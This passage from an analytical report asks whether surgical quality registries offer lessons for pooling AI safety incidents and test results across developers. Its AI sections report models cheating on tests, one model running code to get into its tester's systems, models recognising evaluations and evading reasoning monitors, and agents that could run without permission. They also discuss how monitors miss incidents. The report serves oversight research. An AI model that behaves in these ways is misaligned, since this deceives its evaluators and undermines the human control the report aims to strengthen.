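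Tennessee's collaborative reported gains but had no comparison group. Its ten hospitals did about 14,000 general and vascular operations in 2009 and about 15,000 in 2010. *Reducing Healthcare Costs Facilitated by Surgical Auditing* (Govaert, van Bommel and colleagues, 2015) lists significant falls in wound infections, kidney failure and long periods on a ventilator. Infection Control Today reported savings of about $2.2 million per 10,000 operations. Yet the risk of death was unchanged, and the risk of a deep vein clot rose by 35%. Staff may have been looking harder for clots, and with so many complications tracked, some will rise and others fall by chance.

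Govaert and colleagues also warn of a Hawthorne effect, in which people work more carefully because they know someone is measuring them. Patients still benefit from this as long as it lasts.

The newest evidence is an evaluation of the Illinois collaborative, which has mentors and coaches. It compared 180,582 patients at 48 of the collaborative's hospitals with patients at NSQIP hospitals elsewhere. By the third year, the adjusted rate of death or serious complications had fallen by 25.0% at the Illinois hospitals and by 7.8% in the comparison group.

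The advantage was smaller when the evaluators compared the two groups in a single adjusted model. Taking part in the collaborative lowered the odds by only about 6% (odds ratio 0.94, interval 0.90 to 0.99), which is the safer estimate. Blood clots fell by 20% in Illinois and 5% elsewhere, and superficial wound infections by 27% and 8%, but neither difference was statistically significant in the adjusted comparison. Bilimoria and colleagues, who ran the collaborative, credit its clot project with a 30% reduction across the state, without subtracting the change elsewhere.

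Some of the gain might also have come from joining NSQIP, because 37 of the collaborative's 56 original hospitals were new to it, while the comparison hospitals already belonged. Osborne's results make a large gain from joining unlikely, although new abstractors may also have changed how they recorded cases as they gained experience. On the other hand, some comparison hospitals probably belonged to one of the 20 or so other collaboratives that used NSQIP, which would make the Illinois collaborative look less effective than it was.

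One of the Illinois projects shows how the benefit might arise. At 32 large hospitals, the share of bowel surgery patients who received at least three-quarters of a recommended set of infection precautions rose from 20% to 50%. Patients who received more of the precautions had fewer infections. Superficial infections fell by about 30% overall, but the fall was not quite statistically significant.

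### A meta-analysis that compares something else

People might cite *Change in Adverse Events After Enrollment in the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program* (Montroy, Breau and colleagues, 2016) to show that hospitals need more than data. This meta-analysis pools 11 before-and-after studies covering 35 institutions and 43,010 patients. Superficial wound infections fell by 45% where hospitals ran a formal programme against infection, compared with 19% where they only monitored their NSQIP reports. Infections around the internal organs fell by 40% in hospitals with a programme and did not improve in the others.

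The comparison is weaker than it appears. The "monitoring only" group contains only two studies, from the Tennessee collaborative and 16 hospitals in Michigan. Those hospitals were sharing results and meeting, so they are a poor example of monitoring alone. They also supplied more than 80% of the patients. The nine studies in the other group each describe a project at a single institution.

All seven published projects on wound infection succeeded, a suspiciously high success rate for medical improvement projects. Hospitals have little reason to write up projects that fail. They also tend to start these projects after a bad year, when regression to the mean would improve their results anyway. Some of the studies were very small. One measured clots among only 78 patients, and its confidence interval ran from almost no clots to more than five times as many. Montroy and colleagues acknowledge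 the likely publication bias and say they could not adjust for changes in the patients.

The meta-analysis suggests that some hospitals greatly reduced a complication when they focused on it and changed specific practices, such as keeping patients warm and timing antibiotics correctly. We can't tell from it how often such projects work.

### Why the same programme worked in some hospitals

For one collaborative, the Royal College of Surgeons of England chose 13 hospitals from 29 applicants and helped them operate sooner on patients with acute gallstone disease. The goal was to remove the gallbladder within eight days of the patient's arrival. Stephens, Bamber and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the influences on successful quality improvement in emergency general surgery*, compared these hospitals with the others in England and Wales.

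The share of patients who had surgery in time rose from 9.4% to 14.6% in the collaborative and from 14.2% to 15.3% elsewhere. After allowing for the national trend, the collaborative's relative improvement was 45%. Its members started well behind, partly because the College had picked hospitals with room to improve, and finished close to the national average. But the baseline covered almost 14,000 admissions over two years, so bad luck can't account for much of their poor start. These figures measure only speed, and patients who have surgery sooner do not necessarily survive more often.

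Results varied widely around the average. Eight of the 12 hospitals that completed the programme improved faster than the national trend. Four of those eight at least doubled their rates, including one that went from 8.8% to 25.9%. The other four of the 12 made no significant progress, and a thirteenth hospital dropped out after nine months.

All the hospitals had access to the same meetings, methods and coaching. The successful ones differed mostly in local conditions. Their surgeons and managers agreed on their goals, someone had protected time to lead the work, and the hospital found the extra operating-room capacity needed to operate sooner, which good data alone can't provide.

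Exchanging ideas may also matter less than founders of collaboratives hope. Participants said they valued meeting like-minded colleagues, an outside push and the ability to invoke the College's authority. Stephens and colleagues found that hospitals borrowed some ideas from each other but had much less contact outside the meetings. A member of one highly successful team said they had never needed to consult the other teams. This suggests that, for AI developers, a coordinating centre's deadlines and standing might do as much good as the pooled records. The centre would also need members whose safety teams have time to act.

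### The randomised trials

Randomisation is the cleanest way to account for secular trends. If chance decides which hospitals receive a programme, both groups should change in the same way over the same period, apart from any effect of the programme.

The best-known trial among heart surgeons, *Use of continuous quality improvement to increase use of process measures* (2003), used the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' database. It included 359 hospitals that treated 267,917 patients. All the hospitals already belonged to the registry, so the trial tested the effect of giving members extra help. According to the American College of Cardiology, 124 hospitals received a programme to promote the use of beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, before bypass surgery. Another 120 received a programme to promote the use of a chest-wall artery as the new vessel in patients aged 75 or over, and 115 were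 controls.

The programmes were light: the Society appealed to a leading doctor at each hospital and sent teaching materials and regular reports comparing the hospital with the rest of the country. Use of beta-blockers rose by 7.3 percentage points at hospitals that received the beta-blocker programme and by 3.6 points at control hospitals. Use of the chest artery rose by 8.7 points, compared with 5.4 points at control hospitals, a difference that could be due to chance.

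So about half of the increase in beta-blocker use, and more than half of the increase in use of the artery, would have happened anyway. With the remaining gain of 3.7 percentage points, a hospital doing 300 bypass operations a year would give beta-blockers to about 11 more patients. Small hospitals gained more. AHRQ suggests this may be because the Society gave them materials and leadership they otherwise lacked.

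A second trial in the same database had a similar result. Williams, Delong and colleagues (2011), in *Secondary prevention after coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, randomly assigned 458 hospitals to receive or not receive similar help with prescribing four kinds of drug to patients going home. Prescribing rose in both groups over two years, but markedly faster in the hospitals that received help.

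These trials show that a registry can cause doctors to change what they do, but they did not test whether fewer patients died. The Society successfully promoted giving beta-blockers before bypass surgery, yet the value of this practice to patients was still in dispute a decade later. CTSNet's *Preoperative Beta-Blocker Use Should Not Be a Quality Metric* summarises a later analysis of nearly 44,000 bypass patients in the Society's database, which found that taking the drugs before surgery had no effect on deaths or complications. David Shahian, who chaired the group overseeing the database, disagreed. MDedge reported that he cited almost 30 randomised trials in which the drugs reduced the odds of an irregular heartbeat after surgery by 60% on average. He may be right about heartbeats, and the later analysis was not randomised. A registry could likewise persuade every AI developer to adopt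 a safety test that doesn't detect the danger it is meant to detect.

Evidence from the rest of medicine suggests that giving health workers feedback typically improves their practice by a few percentage points. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026), a systematic review, covers 292 randomised trials in which health workers received measurements of their own practice. In the 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback, the median gain in the desired practice was 2.7 percentage points, and about a quarter of the results showed no gain. Giving larger trials more weight produces an average of 6.2 points. Most trials concerned prescribing or test-ordering, and the review measures what professionals did but does not estimate how patients fared.

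In the review, effects were larger when feedback described an individual's practice instead of a team's, came through a respected colleague, compared people with top performers, and included a plan for what to do next. Comparing people with the average of their peers, as many registries' reports do, made no detectable difference. Feedback also did not work better when people received it repeatedly. These patterns come from comparisons between trials that also differed in other ways, so they are good suggestions for a registry's designers but not proof.

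### A cause that no chart recorded

Registries can also improve care by helping to explain why results differ. Michigan's weight-loss surgeons had a registry that showed large differences in complications. John Birkmeyer and his colleagues suspected that part of the reason was surgeons' manual skill, which abstractors can't judge from a patient's chart.

Twenty surgeons in the collaborative each submitted a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, and other surgeons rated the videos without knowing whose they were. The researchers then looked up each surgeon's results in the registry. The lowest-rated quarter of surgeons had complications in 14.5% of their patients, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. The lowest-rated surgeons also took an average of 137 minutes, compared with 98 for the highest-rated, according to Medical Xpress (2013).

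Both the registry and the videos were needed, because the registry showed who had more complications but not why, and the videos alone could not have shown that elegant surgery was safer. An AI registry might work similarly if engineers from other companies could read a test's full transcripts as well as its score.

Skill may not be the whole explanation. The top and bottom groups had only five surgeons each, and the top-rated surgeons also operated more often, so their teams had more practice. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* used the same ratings to compare complication rates for sleeve gastrectomy, a technically easier operation. The rates were 5.7% for the top group, 6.4% for the middle and 5.5% for the bottom, so ratings of skill at gastric bypass did not predict complications in sleeve gastrectomy.

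After finding a cause, a collaborative also has to find a remedy that works. Birkmeyer proposed coaching by other surgeons, and the collaborative ran a statewide coaching programme from 2015 to 2018. When it began, there was little evidence that coaching surgeons improved patients' outcomes.

### Which parts work, and how to find out

No study described here tests data collection alone, because NSQIP always sends its members reports. The 2015 studies found no clear gain for patients when hospitals received data and reports but no help acting on them. Randomised trials provide fairly secure evidence that adding teaching and an appeal from a respected colleague changes doctors' habits by a few percentage points. Whether patients then benefit depends on which habits change.

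The evidence for coaching, visits and joint projects is promising but less certain. In non-randomised studies, hospitals in the Michigan and Illinois collaboratives did better on complications than hospitals in NSQIP alone, but neither comparison can show which components helped. Illinois introduced 21 components together, and its team wrote in a grant application on Grantome, a database of research funding, that there was "little systematic understanding" of which components of collaboratives work. Visits in northern New England uncovered real problems, but nobody has compared hospitals that received visits with hospitals that received everything except visits.

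A registry could settle this by randomly assigning its members to different levels of help. One group would receive only reports, another reports and coaching, and a third reports, coaching and visits. Grimshaw, Ivers and colleagues, in *Reinvigorating stagnant science*, call for "implementation laboratories", in which researchers test different versions of feedback within existing programmes. If members refused to go without visits, the coordinating centre could randomise the order of visits and compare members already visited with those still waiting. Data on deaths should come from an independent source, so that a change in record-keeping isn't mistaken for a change in care.

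The trial would need about 32,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall from a death rate of 4.5%. It would need more in practice, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results. The 2003 trial had more than 250,000 patients, so national registries could manage a trial this large.

There are too few AI developers to copy that design. If two of five companies were randomly chosen for visits, there would be only ten possible pairs, so even if the visits had no effect, the chosen two would have a one in ten chance of improving the most. A coordinating centre could instead randomise test environments within each company. Engineers from other companies might inspect 100 of 200 environments, chosen at random, and an outside tester could later count the faults remaining in each half. This would suit only minor faults, because no company should leave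 a dangerous one in place for the sake of a comparison.

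## Can AI safety results be compared across developers?

The medical studies could compare hospitals because surgeons agree on what counts as an operation and whether the patient died. AI developers have no equally clear events to count. Neutral testers already compare how well different companies' models perform a fixed set of hacking tasks. Comparing how often those models do something they shouldn't is harder, and for the rarest and worst events it is probably impossible with the data that five or six companies could supply.

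### The AI equivalent of a patient

A surgical registry needs records of patients, operations, and deaths within 30 days, as well as a risk model that predicts how many deaths to expect. Each of these has a rough counterpart in AI.

| In surgery | Nearest equivalent in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The task and the environment in which the model works | The developer often writes the task |
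| Operation | One run, meaning one attempt at the task | A run can last a minute or several days |
| Death within 30 days | A defined unwanted action, such as entering an outside system | Somebody has to notice it |
| Risk model | A formula for how often a typical model would misbehave on that task | It needs results from many models on similar tasks |

A developer that writes its own tests decides how hard they are, whereas a hospital mostly treats whoever arrives. The developer can also make a test hard by accident. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking test that AISI had set up wrongly, so that no model could solve it. The model being tested kept looking for a way to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. Two companies with identical models could record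 different numbers of incidents only because one had more broken tests.

AI safety failures can be harder to detect than deaths, which doctors rarely overlook. Nobody noticed Anthropic's January breach until August, so a registry that followed each run for 30 days would have recorded that run as safe.

Clinical risk adjustment removes differences that surgeons can't control, such as a patient's age, but AI developers create some of the differences between their models. For example, a model's hacking skill affects how often it breaks into systems, and adjusting for that skill would excuse the developer for building a more dangerous model. Adjusting for the difficulty of the task seems fair. Whether to adjust for permissions depends on what is being compared. A registry should adjust for them when comparing how well models behave, but not when comparing how safely companies run their models,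 because each company decides how much freedom to give its model.

A risk model also needs enough events. A common rule of thumb is that a logistic regression needs about ten events, such as deaths, for each variable. By that rule, the 387 deaths that the northern New England surgeons reviewed could support more than 30 variables, while Anthropic's four serious breaches couldn't support one. Lesser misconduct is far more common. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of AISI's hacking tests. A thousand runs at that rate would produce about 140 cases, enough for about 14 variables. A workable risk model would probably have to start with such misconduct, with the serious breaches studied case by case.

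### Choosing a denominator

Developers could report incidents per run, task, hour of agent work or customer, and the choice can change which developer looks safer. Suppose two models each complete 10,000 tasks and each enter an outside system ten times, but one takes two hours per task and the other takes one. Their rates per task are identical, but the faster model's hourly rate is twice as high, at one incident per 1,000 hours instead of one per 2,000, because it finishes the same work sooner.

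A bigger problem is deciding which runs to include. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs for breaches and later searched roughly 481 million records. If it divided the same number of breaches by the larger figure instead of the smaller, its breach rate would fall more than a thousandfold, even though no model had changed.

Hospitals calculate the death rate for bypass surgery by dividing bypass deaths by bypass operations, not by all patients. AI developers could similarly count only the runs in which the event could have happened. For breaches of outside systems, those are runs in which the model could run code and had some route to the internet. Customers' requests for recipes would then be excluded from the denominator. This rule is hard to apply because in several of the 2026 cases the testers believed the model had no route to the internet, so a developer working from its own records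 would have left those runs out.

### When weaker monitoring gives a better record

A registry also needs data on what share of incidents each developer detects. Suppose developer A detects 4 incidents in 2 million agent-hours (an agent-hour is one agent working for one hour) and developer B detects 12 in 3 million. A's detected rate is 2 per million agent-hours, and B's is 4. If A detects 30% of its incidents and B detects 90%, dividing each count by the share detected gives an estimated total of about 13 incidents for each developer. The estimated rates are then about 6.7 per million agent-hours for A and 4.4 for B, so A has the higher estimated rate despite its lower detected rate.

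| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents detected | 4 | 12 |
| Agent-hours | 2 million | 3 million |
| Detected per million hours | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Share of incidents caught | 30% | 90% |
| Estimated true incidents | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Estimated true incidents per million hours | 6.7 | 4.4 |

A looks twice as safe as B on the raw figures. After the correction, A's incident rate is 50% higher than B's, because A had the same number of incidents in fewer hours. Ranking developers by detected incidents would put A first largely because A failed to detect most of its incidents.

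The corrected figures don't show which company is safer, because counts of 4 and 12 are small enough for chance to affect them greatly. Even if the detection rates were known exactly, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 1.8 to 17 per million hours for A and from about 2.3 to 7.8 for B, so B's interval lies entirely within A's. The registry's data could show that A needs better monitoring, but not that A's models behave worse.

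In practice nobody knows the detection rates exactly. The overall rate is the share of work a company monitors multiplied by the share of incidents its monitoring catches in that work. A company that watched 40% of its agents' hours and caught 75% of the incidents in them would have A's detection rate of 30%, assuming incidents were equally common in the hours it didn't watch. A company can easily look up how much work it monitors, but to estimate the share of incidents it catches, it needs incidents it already knows about.

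Developers can estimate their monitors' detection rates by planting staged incidents in the logs and counting how many are flagged. If A planted 100 and caught 30, the 95% interval for its detection rate would be about 21% to 40%. That uncertainty alone would put its true incident rate anywhere from 5 to 9 per million hours. AISI similarly checked the automated monitor it uses to look for cheating against examples that staff had identified by hand. With both methods, the known examples may be easier to spot than the ones nobody has found, so AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

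Another way is to have two reviewers search the same logs separately, adapting a method ecologists use to count fish. Say the first finds 20 incidents, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's incidents, so the 15 are probably about half of the total, which makes 30. Together the reviewers found 25, so both missed about five. This works only if incidents missed by one reviewer are no more likely than others to be missed by the other. Two monitors built on the same AI model would probably share blind spots, so their lists would overlap more and the estimate would be too low.

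Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning either. AISI needed a different kind of monitoring to detect its own incident in July. Its *Incident Report* describes how the security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems during a routine test. A tester who checked only whether the model had solved the task could have recorded that run as normal.

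Other industries have estimated how many incidents go unreported. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. More than ten systems contributed reports, and air traffic staff reported some collisions that nobody else had and added detail to others. An AI registry would need to estimate what share of incidents each member reports before anyone could conclude much from the members' incident rates.

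### How little a clean record proves

Imagine that a developer runs a test 1,000 times and the model never does anything dangerous. The true failure rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, statisticians ask which rate p would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. A clean record over 1,000 runs is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a model would fail about 3,000 times in a million similar runs, so the clean record is weak reassurance about a heavily used product. For an event as rare as Anthropic's breaches, at one in about 47,000 runs, a developer would need about 141,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even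 one.

Pooling results from five developers as a single sample assumes that they all ran the same test on the same model, when each has its own model and test. Under that assumption, if each developer had 1,000 clean runs, pooling them would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 3 ÷ 5,000, or 0.06%.

Suppose four of the models never fail and the fifth fails in 0.2% of runs. The fifth would still get through 1,000 runs without a failure about one time in seven. The pooled bound of 0.06% would then be correct for the average of the five models, which is 0.04%, but too low by a factor of more than three for the fifth. A million runs of that model would produce about 2,000 failures, compared with at most 600 expected from the pooled bound.

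Identical tests don't fix this, and they also narrow what developers learn. If all five developers run the same 1,000 tasks, they learn a lot about those tasks but nothing about situations the tasks leave out. Anthropic's 2026 breaches happened in a kind of situation that its earlier exercises hadn't included.

Pooling clean results is less useful to developers than it seems. A hospital registry can pool results from Maine and Vermont because human hearts are much the same in both states. An AI registry would have to find out, among other things, how similar two companies' models are.

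### Same model, same tests, different scores

Results can differ widely even when one tester runs one model on one set of tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, and the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. METR could treat the runs in which the model cheated in three ways.

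| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that under METR's usual rule for handling cheating, the model scored about the same as Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Under the most generous rule, its time horizon was nearly seven working weeks. R&D World reports that excluding the cheating runs removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval, and that METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Two developers who chose different rules in good faith could have reported figures for the same model that differed by a factor of 24.

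Testing effort affects results as much as scoring does. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A tester who makes one attempt would probably report a failure, while one who makes 50 would probably report a success. Both reports would be accurate, but a database that recorded only "pass" or "fail" would show a disagreement.

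Testers also get different levels of access to each model. OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version of the model without its usual safeguards. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left them out when it compared how models reason about cheating. AISI's monitor uses a model's reasoning as well as its actions, so it may also have caught less of those two models' cheating. Their measured cheating rates would then be too low compared with those of models whose reasoning AISI could read.

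### Old models and leaked tests

Clinical registries can spend a year collecting enough cases because procedures such as bypass surgery change slowly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that pace, the oldest results in a report covering four quarters would come from models about a third as capable in those areas as the newest ones, and an average over the year would not describe any model that a company had sold.

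Shared tests also become less useful over time. If the questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model may score well because it has seen the answers, a problem known as contamination. This can happen without cheating, for example if someone posts a transcript online and a later model trains on it. Developers can also learn which abilities raise scores on a test and focus on those.

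The usual defence is to keep the questions secret. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* by simulating six developers, a tester, a regulator, the media, funders and 51 groups of customers. They measured the gap between each model's published scores and how well it served the customers whose needs were closest to the test. Secret questions narrowed the gap on most tests but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the secret version rewarded. This suggests that secrecy can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing, though the simulation's rules were set by hand and Dave and colleagues offer it as a source of hypotheses.

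Members of a pooled registry learn most from a test when they can see the questions, but they also train the models being tested, so sharing the questions risks contamination. The coordinating centre could keep one set of questions secret for comparison and share another for learning, replacing the secret set from time to time. Even then, testing a model on its developer's own servers sends the questions to that developer, which would have to promise not to keep them.

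### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. This matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

The distortion can be large enough to make comparison meaningless. Suppose two models misbehave in 10% of the runs they take to be real and in none of the runs they recognise as tests. If the first recognises 80% of tests and the second 20%, the first would misbehave in 2% of test runs and the second in 8%, so the first would look four times as safe. In real use, both would misbehave in 10% of runs if they took every run to be real.

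There is some evidence for this worry. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the document released with the model, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing about an evaluation than its predecessor did. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). The card also reports that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

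AISI had the same difficulty when it replayed its July incident with other models. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often than the one involved, and more often said that they were in a test. Anthropic's training may have made them safer, or they may have attacked less because they recognized the replay. The attack rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and both may be partly right.

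A registry can't correct for this by lowering every score, because a model that wrongly believes it is being tested can also behave worse. In Anthropic's 2026 breaches, the models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation, and those that believed it had less reason to hold back. Evaluators could record how often a model mentions being in a test and report results separately for runs where it does and doesn't. That would help, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

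### What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

OpenAI tested four kinds of behaviour and found that no model did best overall. The Claude models were best at sticking to a system's instructions when a user pushed against them, but they were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, which here covers deceptive behaviour in pursuit of a goal. On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. A common test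 cannot settle whether refusing is safer than risking a wrong answer, because that depends on whether the user is, for example, writing a quiz or checking a drug dose.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to support misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned. Among OpenAI's models, o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more often cooperated with misuse, such as requests for drug-making instructions.

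OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the scores support few conclusions. One of its jailbreak tests disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways and used an automatic grader to mark the answers. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. When staff read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which tended to mark a polite change of subject as compliance and did so more often with Claude. OpenAI had used the same grader for every model, but this favoured the models whose style of refusal the grader classified more accurately.

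Another test replayed conversations that OpenAI's testers had developed to make particular OpenAI models fail. Claude did well, as OpenAI had expected, because nobody had searched for Claude's weak points. In one case from the same test, the system prompt required the models to speak only in poems, and a user then described a friend's apparent allergic reaction. All the models gave plain medical advice instead, which the scoring rules counted as a failure although it was obviously the right response.

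The results also depended on settings. Opus 4 did worse on the scheming tests with its reasoning switched on than with it off, so a registry entry labelled only "Opus 4" would have been ambiguous. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the companies published on 27 August.

The exercise was weak as a comparison but more useful as an exchange of tests, which did not require a ranking. OpenAI said that some of Anthropic's scenarios, including those on whistleblowing, explored specialised areas outside its own priorities, and that the exercise had led it to re-examine some of its own tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic also saw the purpose as developing better practice.

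In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a second round of testing with their lawyers, under a legally binding agreement to look for flaws and dangers in each other's models, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Each company would have had access to the models the other was already selling but not to its unreleased ones, and both would have promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays an account that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. The agreement would have missed some of the most important cases, such as the Hugging Face breach, in which an unreleased model took part.

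### Common tests run by neutral bodies

Government testers have avoided some of these problems by running the same tests on different developers' models themselves. AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes how AISI and its American counterpart tested o1 together in late 2024, before its release.

AISI's hacking tests come closest to a common test set. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 narrow tasks in four levels of difficulty. AISI also builds simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack step by step. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one from start to finish. AISI has used its tests to compare the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier, and found the two about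 equal. In 2025, models that anyone could download lagged the leaders by six to ten months.

These comparisons across developers are believable because one team chose the tasks, the tools and the scoring. But they measure what a model can do, which is easier than measuring what it tends to do, because a model may behave well only because it suspects a test. A model that completes an attack has shown that it can, even if it suspects a test.

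AISI's work on cheating shows that behaviour can be compared across developers, at least to some extent. It ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same hacking tests and counted as cheating any action outside the scope of the task or against its rules. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, and more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. AISI takes this to mean that a model's training, and not just its ability, strongly affects how often it cheats. A registry might help produce findings like this, which no developer could have reached from its own models. But the result covers only cheating in one kind of test, and nobody has shown that a model with a lower cheating rate is less likely to break into a real company.

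METR has gone furthest in assessing several developers together. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make one that would be hard to stop.

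METR chose not to compare the four companies, although it had better material for doing so than anyone else outside them. It says it tried to avoid inviting conspicuous comparisons on capabilities or safety, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. Participants could also remove non-public information, and METR noted a removal only if it thought it was highly relevant to its conclusions. The exercise produced one judgement about the industry as a whole, which is valuable but does not show a company how it compares with its peers. METR provisionally planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

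### What developers could standardise now

Much of the difficulty in comparing results comes from missing information, which developers could supply on a common form. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that developers' use of standard documents describing their models is uneven, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their models. Four things seem ready for a shared standard.

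- **Definitions.** As of July 2025, Wei and Heim found no consensus on what an AI incident was. Since then the American agencies have published usable definitions. Wei and Heim's own scheme also separates a hazard, such as a test environment with an open internet connection, from the situation that arises when somebody runs a model in it. A form could ask plain questions of fact in that order: was there a connection, did the model use it, did it enter anyone's system, and did it do damage?
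- **Test conditions.** The record should list the tools, permissions, internet access, number of attempts, time allowed, safeguards switched off, reasoning setting, and the rule for scoring cheating.
- **Monitoring coverage.** Each member should report what share of its agents' work it monitors and how many planted incidents its monitors catch.
- **Model version.** A product's name isn't enough, since METR received two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that differed in their safeguards.

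A coordinating centre could go further and borrow the idea of expected deaths. Each developer would run the same reference model, perhaps a publicly downloadable one, through its own tests. If the reference model misbehaves in 10% of runs at company A and 5% at company B, A's tests are harder. Suppose A's own model misbehaves in 6% of runs and B's in 4%. A's ratio of observed to expected misbehaviour is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6, and B's is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, so A does better after adjustment even though its raw rate is higher. The method assumes that a harder test raises every model's rate of misbehaviour by roughly the same proportion. The OpenAI exercise gives some reason to doubt that, since its tests exploited weaknesses particular to certain models. Repeating the comparison with a few different reference models would show how much the result depends on the choice of model.

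A standard form can't remove other differences, such as whether a model detects that it is being tested, or how developers weigh an unhelpful refusal against a harmful answer. Serious breaches are also too rare to rank companies by.

Comparing a developer's new model with its previous one is easier than comparing models from different developers. The company can run both on the same day with the same tools, scoring and monitors, so most differences between companies don't affect the result. It can also describe the change to other members without disclosing its rates. Evaluation awareness remains a problem, because the newer model may be better at recognising the test. But if three members found that a particular kind of training had reduced cheating in their own models, the others would have good reason to try it, even without knowing whose model cheated least.

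## Would rival developers take part and report fully?

A common reporting form is useful only if developers fill it in, even for incidents that embarrass them. Many hospitals were willing to file comparable reports. Some wanted to see how they compared with others, some had surgeons who needed to take part for certification, and in Michigan an insurer paid them. AI developers would probably join a registry too, since several already belong to a sharing scheme, but getting them to report their worst incidents would be harder.

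### Which hospitals joined, and what they pay

Almost every American hospital that does heart surgery belongs to the thoracic surgeons' database, but participation grew slowly. Jacobs, Shahian and colleagues (2022), in *Current Penetration, Completeness, and Representativeness of The Society of Thoracic Surgeons Adult*, matched the database to Medicare's records of bypass operations. In 2000, ten years after the database opened, 45% of the hospitals that did bypass surgery on Medicare patients took part. By 2018, 95% did (949 of 1,004).

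NSQIP, the general surgery programme, has reached a much smaller share. The American College of Surgeons counted 656 participating hospitals in 2024. Definitive Healthcare, a data company, counted slightly fewer and put the share at about 8% of all American hospitals. That figure understates NSQIP's reach among the hospitals it is meant for, because many hospitals do little major surgery.

Cost may explain part of the difference. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' *Why participate in the STS National Database?* lists a fee of $6,500 for adult heart surgery if most participating surgeons are members, and $9,750 otherwise. NSQIP costs $28,826 a year, or $11,087 for small and rural hospitals, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Program Fees*. The hospital also has to employ a trained abstractor, whose salary is probably higher than the fee.

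The Society's listed reasons to join include comparison with national and regional competitors and meeting a requirement for surgeons to keep their board certification. AI has no equivalent to the certification requirement, since engineers don't lose their professional standing if their employer stays out of a registry.

### How Michigan's insurer pays for collaboration

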